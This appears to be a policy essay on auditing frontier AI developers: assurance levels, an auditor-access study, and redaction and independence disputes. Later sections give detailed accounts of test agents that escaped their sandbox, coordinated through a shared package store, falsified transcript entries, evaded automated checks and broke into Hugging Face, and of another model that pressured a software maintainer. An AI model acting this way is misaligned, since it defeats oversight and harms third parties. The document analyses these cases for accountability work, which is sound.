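*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell audits apart. Each level indicates how confident an auditor is in its conclusions and requires a certain amount of time and access. Several co-authors work for METR and other organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in seeing more audits.

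### The four levels

Auditors can have black-box, gray-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights. Auditors also need access to the company itself, including its decision records and staff. Each level in the table includes the access of the levels above it.

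| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
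| 2: moderate assurance | Months, at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; any staff member or process; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Rigged monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
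| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

Even at level 1, an auditor sees more than a paying customer. The auditor can read the model's written reasoning, see the numerical scores behind its choice of words and switch off the filters that block some requests. But the auditor still has to trust most of what the company says about itself.

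Audits at levels 1 and 2 are better at finding mistakes than lies. A level 2 auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very skeptical outsider would not rely on even a level 3 audit when the stakes are very high. They suggest level 4 for purposes such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to any agreement on AI safety.

In January 2026, they judged that auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

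The cost estimates are very rough. A level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on a $1 million audit, plus its own staff's time, so price is a weak reason for a large developer to refuse one.

The levels also describe how much of the company an auditor examines. An audit can be right about one product and still give a false impression of the company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor might examine the best-behaved model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might change a filter the week after the audit. The company might also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. An auditor who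 looked only at OpenAI's released products would have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, because it began in a test environment.

### One claim at three levels

Suppose a developer releases a model on June 10 and says it followed its release checks. Its policy requires staff to run a bioweapons test on the final version of the model, and a safety committee to approve the results before release. But staff tested a version from May 20, the company then trained the model further, and the committee met on June 12.

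At level 1, the auditor reads the policy and the completed checklist, gets a signed statement that the committee approved the release, and asks senior staff who reports to whom. The auditor would notice if the checklist had no entry for the bioweapons test, but not if someone had filled it in on June 13 and dated it June 9. The auditor could honestly report only that the company's documents were consistent with its claim.

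At level 2, the auditor also gets the committee's records and samples of the testing logs, and can see from them that the committee met two days late. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether the released model has the same statistical signature as the model that staff tested. A mismatch would expose the second violation. Interviewing several committee members would help the auditor learn whether they discussed the results or just signed a form.

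Brundage and colleagues give an example of a level 2 conclusion, in which the auditor has "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The conclusion applies only to that deployment. Suppose the company had also given one large customer a special version of a different model, with weaker filters and no checks. If that version was outside the auditor's sample, a clean report on the main release would be accurate, but people could easily misread it as a report on the whole company.

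A level 3 auditor would already be working with the company when the committee was due to meet. The auditor would follow the decision as it happened, read staff messages about it and use automatic monitoring to see the special version go live. The auditor could then object before the release, when an objection could still prevent harm. The remaining danger is that the company has rigged the monitoring.

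For this claim, most of the improvement from level 1 to level 2 comes from records and interviews, which reveal little about how the developer builds its models. A developer could therefore let an auditor check its release process without exposing much about its trade secrets, though it has more reason to worry about them when an auditor asks to see inside the model.

### When access to a model's internals helps

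Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, compared with asking it more questions or using more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the audit using only what the auditor could see. They then varied how many of the model's layers the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times, on three tasks:

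- **Fairness:** estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two categories).
- **Manipulation:** detecting whether a developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input, using 1,500 small classifiers. For example, a lender might hide how its model treats one applicant by giving the auditor the result for someone else.
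- **Lies:** detecting whether a reply is a lie, using four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and in some cases their instructions told them to deceive the user.

For manipulation and lies, the score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

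| Task | More queries | A larger probe | More access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Reduces the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, with moderately large probes | Reduces it by 0.02 to 0.10 | Reduces it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulation | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except with the smallest probes | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies | Adds about 0.17 to the score without internal access, but 0.06 with it | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data | Adds 0.13 for the layer nearest the output, then 0.01 or less for each further layer |

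The value of deeper access depended on the task. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by seeing enough outputs. But an auditor who saw only the model's predictions could detect manipulation no better than by guessing, however many queries it made, because the false answer is a plausible output. Access to the layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer kept information about the input that later layers had lost.

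For detecting lies, the results suggest that a company could share one layer's activity without handing over the whole model, and the auditor would lose little. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90 on average, while one with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Mistral's model was an exception, since the probe kept improving with access to deeper layers.

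These figures are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the probes on. On new kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a user states a harmful intention and the model departs from its usual answer, the probes were close to guessing on two of the three models tested. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the first kind of lie. An auditor who reported a score of 0.99 without saying which lies the probes were trained on would give false confidence.

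The experiment can't show how much access an auditor of a frontier model needs. Each classifier had only five inputs and fewer than a thousand parameters. The language models were much more realistic, but they were instructed to lie, and a model that deceives people for some other reason may work differently internally. The researchers also knew which replies were lies, but an auditor looking for unknown deception would not.

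A simple probe can also miss what a better method would find with the same access, so the scores are a lower limit on what auditors could achieve. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a team with both found a model's hidden objective and a team that could only query the model did not. None of the three tasks involved company records, which an auditor would need in order to check the release on June 10.

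The experiment therefore supports basing an auditor's access on the question they have to answer. A rule could allow fairness auditors many queries and require some internal access for anyone who has to detect manipulated evidence. Brundage and colleagues' levels are useful for comparing whole audits, but a single level may not show that an auditor had a lot of access to the records and little to the model, or the reverse.

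### What METR read and the public didn't

METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what outsiders can miss. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below "a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

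METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 using a leading indicator from the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because one of Anthropic's risk thresholds depended on whether AI had doubled its pace of progress. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close the company was to the threshold.

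METR reached its own conclusions in a companion assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The time and access resembled those of a level 2 audit, although METR's question was narrower than whether the company's safety practices worked.

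Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both of METR's publications. In the review, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. In the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

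The public could still read METR's main estimate that progress had roughly doubled, and Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 times the earlier rate. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence, and nobody outside can check.

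By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a more reassuring note that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report mentions it. Readers of the two documents can tell that they should rely more on METR's judgment in one case than in the other. Every published audit should include such a note, written by the auditor.

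A reviewer can judge redactions best by comparing the public and private versions of a report. METR had both drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer can also help readers by listing which evidence they can see for themselves, as METR (2026) did in March when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR disagreed with Anthropic even though it had private access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. Publishing both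 versions was a good idea because readers could see how METR's opinion had changed after Anthropic responded.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

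The companies worried about trade secrets, especially if evaluators working inside their offices later took information to a rival. But a person familiar with past dealings with the companies said that information the companies consider valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. Some experts feared that, without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

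Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports until they had become familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports, but said that it normally took out confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

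Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A company with this power can remove evidence readers need to judge the evaluators' conclusions, and METR's November assessment showed how much evidence that could be.

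The companies' concern about trade secrets is legitimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. METR needed data on training computation to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing, and a competitor would value the same data. Anthropic and METR could therefore disagree in good faith about a paragraph containing such figures.

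The bigger problem is that the company has the final say over disputed redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summarized or redacted report while directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. A regulator with the full report could also decide whether each disputed redaction was justified. Many of the redacted secrets should lose value as newer models come out, so a rule could make redactions expire after a year or two unless the company showed that publication would still do harm.

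Reuters also described two proposals to prevent leaks, and both could weaken audits. One would have a company's employees observe evaluators. Staff would probably speak less freely in front of a colleague, and the company might learn which tests to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that keep the company from watching or influencing the tests. They suggest protecting secrets by other means, such as monitored devices, work on the company's premises under strict confidentiality terms, and penalties for auditors who leak.

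The other proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals, who can't forget one company's training methods while working at a rival. If the ban applied to whole organizations, it could rule out comparisons like METR's study of four companies, and there are already few qualified evaluators.

### Who pays and who chooses

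Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting company Accenture. Being paid by Anthropic gives Faculty the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired under the Illinois law.

Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules on auditor independence at each level. At level 1, auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they would also need income from a range of clients and a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. That requirement seems worth adopting at level 2, where auditors already rely heavily on their own judgment about which problems are serious.

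METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the assessment, mostly to analyze data, which seems a minor benefit. Its dependence on the company for access is a more serious concern. Even an unpaid evaluator can lose future access if it publishes an unwelcome finding, and it can do much less useful work without that access. A legal right of access would be the best protection. Until auditors have one, they could report an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason, a practice that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing.

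Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field is small and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models. That is true, but it is also a reason for audit reports to disclose such ties, so that readers don't first learn about them from a journalist.

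A developer's power to choose its auditor may matter as much as its power to pay one, because a company that can turn down any auditor can avoid the one it fears most. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same day, it offered "wide-ranging access" to the organization that had reviewed OpenAI's incidents. Anthropic may have had good reasons for preferring one reviewer.

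Someone with less at stake could make the choice. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself.

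Such a body would keep a single developer from picking a friendly auditor, but the developers together might still control it. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would oversee the auditors, set standards subject to government approval, and have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the nonprofit could assign each of them an auditor, but it would need enough skilled auditors to do so. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator too.

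## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what outside investigators could see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices finding out what the agents had done and why. Goyal and colleagues call this the only outside investigation of the breach. The investigation is a good test of how much an accident investigator can learn about AI agents when the developer decides what to hand over.

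### What happened, and who knew when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Many had impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could use a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. From July 11 to 13 they were inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

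The dates below come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's security responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the internal network and using the software store as a message board |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI's responders, then JFrog, which makes the store's software | Agents had taken administrator control of the store through an unknown flaw |
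| July 16 | The public and law enforcement, from Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken in, and nobody knew which model it ran on |
| July 17 | Hugging Face, from OpenAI | OpenAI, as a customer, wanted to know whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face intrusion |
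| July 21 | The public, from OpenAI | The same |

OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on July 19 concerned a different attack. While investigating that attack, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail in the story.

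OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and told the public the next day, but the delay came earlier. On June 27 the on-call staff knew about the message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An investigator would want to know why the June 27 finding did not reach the people who approved the restart, but the outside team had agreed not to examine this.

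### Seven questions, and what they left out

METR had just asked for this kind of access. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

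The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. The answers here condense those in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not meant for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use |
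| What instructions did the agents have? | An ExploitGym task, with an order to use only the specified flaw; later, requests from other agents |
| What were the key actions, in order? | Setting up the main message board on July 8, finding Hugging Face credentials on July 10, breaking in on July 11 |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored; many recognized that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway |
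| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, mainly because so many of its tasks were impossible |

OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a fair one, but the agreement excluded the obvious related question of how training made the model behave this way. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good.

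OpenAI also set the period as June 26 to July 13. This left out the first message boards, which agents had used during training in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, when agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster and may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. The July 19 attack is at least as important as the Hugging Face intrusion for anyone worried about a developer losing control of its models.

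On most of the excluded topics, the public has only OpenAI's own account, which includes some serious admissions. OpenAI found that the research model cheated and probed its surroundings more often as training went on, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded this. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it had retained its outside experts to assist its lawyers, and CrowdStrike's work for the company is a weak substitute for a published outside check.

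### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The team started with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day.

OpenAI's staff had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the team could not tell what the search had missed. To check, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board during their second visit, on August 5 and 6, and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

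The team wrote in their next draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected these transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had touched the main board, so the team could see exactly what the search would include.

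They then repeated the test with 100 new messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action | 6 |
| Found nothing | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. They estimate that they could read only a bit over 90% of the activity, because some transcripts stopped early and others lost sections when an agent's computer reset to an earlier state.

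This is a good method that other investigators could use, because the evidence came from two separate records, the board and the transcripts, and a gap in one could show up in the other. But the sample could not include an agent that wrote nothing on the main board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. The copy of the board could also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained enough control to delete messages. The team thought it unlikely that they had deleted any.

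The extra data changed the findings. Only on the third visit did the investigators learn that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. Until then, they had also thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing on the board, was a project stage, when it was part of two agents' names. If the team had published after the first visit, it would have based its report on roughly 30% of the activity and stated that it could not draw confident conclusions. The team's main leverage was its freedom to describe that limitation publicly.

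The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mostly about their understanding of the incident and how OpenAI had assembled the data. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to request each dataset.

### A model that nobody could query

The investigators had no access to the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

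Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it ruled out the most informative kind of experiment, which is to rerun the model from the critical moment, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but could not test whether the agent would have joined without that reason. A developer could keep such a model in an isolated facility and let investigators rerun it there under supervision.

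This kind of rerun was possible for another incident that July, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reported that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that the test had run with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. The institute's replays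 are the stronger evidence about the model, because they rule out the explanation that it merely failed to realize a real person was involved. Anthropic's account of the settings shows that the people running the test had also made choices. Readers could compare the two accounts because the tester and the developer each published one, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was both tester and developer.

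### How far to trust the agents' logs

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. This is a big gap when hundreds of agents are reacting to each other, because investigators need the order of events to work out which agent copied which.

So the team estimated the times. Agents sometimes saw the time, for example when they asked the computer for the date, and the investigators spaced the other actions evenly between these moments. To check the method, they hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. Over about 139,000 attempts, half the predictions were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. But an estimate could be wrong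 by hours where an agent rarely saw the time.

Falsified entries were a worse problem. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that an agent had faked. In one, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then pause. The transcript shows an immediate reply of "SPOOFTEST", because the computer had run a different command. The team found only small, obvious tests like this one, but it can't rule out better fakes, since a successful one would look like an ordinary entry.

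Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They falsified records and attacked Hugging Face largely because of this belief. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

For an accident investigator, whether an agent could alter the record matters more than why it would. Carmakers can assume that a car will not edit its own crash recorder, but nobody can now assume this about an AI agent. In its October 2026 post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argues that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, the record would have to come from a system the agent can't reach, and the developer would need to keep a second record, such as network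 traffic, to compare it with.

The last reason for caution is that the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to run the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took a while to catch. One AI analyst described how an agent in the transcripts had sent Hugging Face malicious code under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their AI analysts were lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

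They had little choice, because three people could not have read the material in six days. But a different model could have rechecked a sample. Hugging Face ran its analysis on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, after the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. An investigator could run such a model on OpenAI's premises without sending secrets to a competitor. The METR and Redwood team had trouble with the same kind of filter until OpenAI removed it for them, so an investigator's terms should include access to a capable model without such a filter.

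### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside team each had a different view of the intrusion. Hugging Face saw what reached its systems. It later recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had hijacked, and pieced together about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, although they also read some search query records.

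Hugging Face's work was impressive for the victim of an attack, but on July 16 it could not say whose model had attacked it. It recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution. It could identify OpenAI only after OpenAI contacted it, which is a strong argument for requiring developers to warn victims directly.

The accounts disagree about why the agents broke in. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives the same explanation. The outside team found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, and that many were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution. The team's explanation is more convincing because it rests on reasoning from about 1,300 transcripts and explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. Hugging Face had only the agents' commands to go on, so stealing solutions was a natural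 guess. It is less clear why OpenAI, which had the transcripts, gave the simpler explanation.

OpenAI and the outside team also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see". The outside team found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and guessed that an automated scorer would have read the same kind of transcript. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log. If they don't, an agent could fool the system OpenAI now relies on to catch the next incident. OpenAI says its new monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

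Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the two reports. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. One more question, about which log the monitors read, would probably have been enough to settle it.

The accounts agree more closely about the impossible tasks. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drew agents to the board. It doesn't excuse what they did there, because a model that attacks a bystander when given an impossible task will be given more such tasks after its release.

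### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report. OpenAI removed details of how the research model was trained and used. It also limited quotations from agents' reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report to OpenAI had included more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report mentions it.

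OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team edited the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. These edits are harder to assess than redactions, which leave visible gaps, because readers can't tell from the final text whether a sentence was softened.

A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong praised the authors in a response to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, but accused OpenAI of using restrictive terms to get the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter argued that METR and Redwood's access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted a neutral body to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating American plane crashes.

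The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write in a footnote that they knew their work might lead developers to stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They say this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Their worry is reasonable, because no law required OpenAI to let them in, and a company that regretted giving access could refuse next time. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) calls OpenAI's provision of staff and transcripts "an excellent precedent".

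The critic is right about the terms, but the findings are more reliable than the terms would suggest. The team published several things that OpenAI had reason to dislike, including the falsified transcripts and the fact that a model already on sale had joined the attack. They reported that no agent in their data tried to alert a human, and that only three to six considered it. The terms did harm mainly by putting some questions off limits. The public would probably have learned more if OpenAI had kept its right to redact but dropped the limits on scope than if it had done the reverse.

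Investigators with legal powers like those of the UK's vehicle inspectors would not have to be less candid to get access. Until such investigators exist, a developer could give a regulator both the team's first draft and the published version, so that the regulator could see whether the edits had corrected errors or softened conclusions.

### Grading the records against IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a robotics standard, has separate levels for each audience. Its investigator scale allows a rough comparison between what OpenAI handed over and what Hugging Face had. The levels are cumulative, so missing a property required at one level rules out that level and all higher ones.

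| Level | Property | OpenAI's transcripts | Hugging Face's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surroundings, for playback | Mostly present: what each agent read and received | Present for its own systems |
| 2 | Time-stamped log of inputs and actions | No times for individual actions | Present for the actions it recovered |
| 3 | Standard format, with high-level decisions | Decisions present, format not described | Commands, but not decisions |
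| 4 | Reasons for decisions | Present, as written reasoning | Absent |
| 5 | Tools for viewing the log | Investigators built their own | Built its own analysis |

OpenAI's transcripts reach only level 1, while Hugging Face's records reach level 2. This seems backward, because the transcripts were far more informative about why the attack happened. OpenAI could easily have raised its transcripts to level 2 by storing the time with each action, and they could have reached level 4 if they had also been in a standard format.

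Level 4 needs care with AI agents because an agent's written reasoning may omit what influenced the agent, as experiments with planted hints have found. In this case, the reasoning was often incriminating. Agents openly discussed how to cheat, which makes their reasoning more credible than a flattering account would be. They also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. If models learn that someone does, this evidence could become less reliable.

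The scale's more serious weakness is that none of its levels requires the log to be kept where the machine cannot tamper with it. A disclosure tier for AI investigators has to add that requirement. Without it, a set of transcripts with perfect time stamps and a faked result in every fourteenth one would get the same grade as a clean set.

### Did California's law require a report?

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Goyal and colleagues also write that the hack did not trigger mandatory reporting. LawAI, which researches AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether it did.

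Three of the statute's four definitions of an incident don't cover the intrusion, because they require deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents' conduct meets the first half of that definition fairly well. According to OpenAI, they forged administrator credentials that its software accepted as genuine, and they got around its network controls. They also faked the results of commands. They were mostly trying to fool automated systems, but the statute refers to "controls or monitoring" and does not require deceiving a person.

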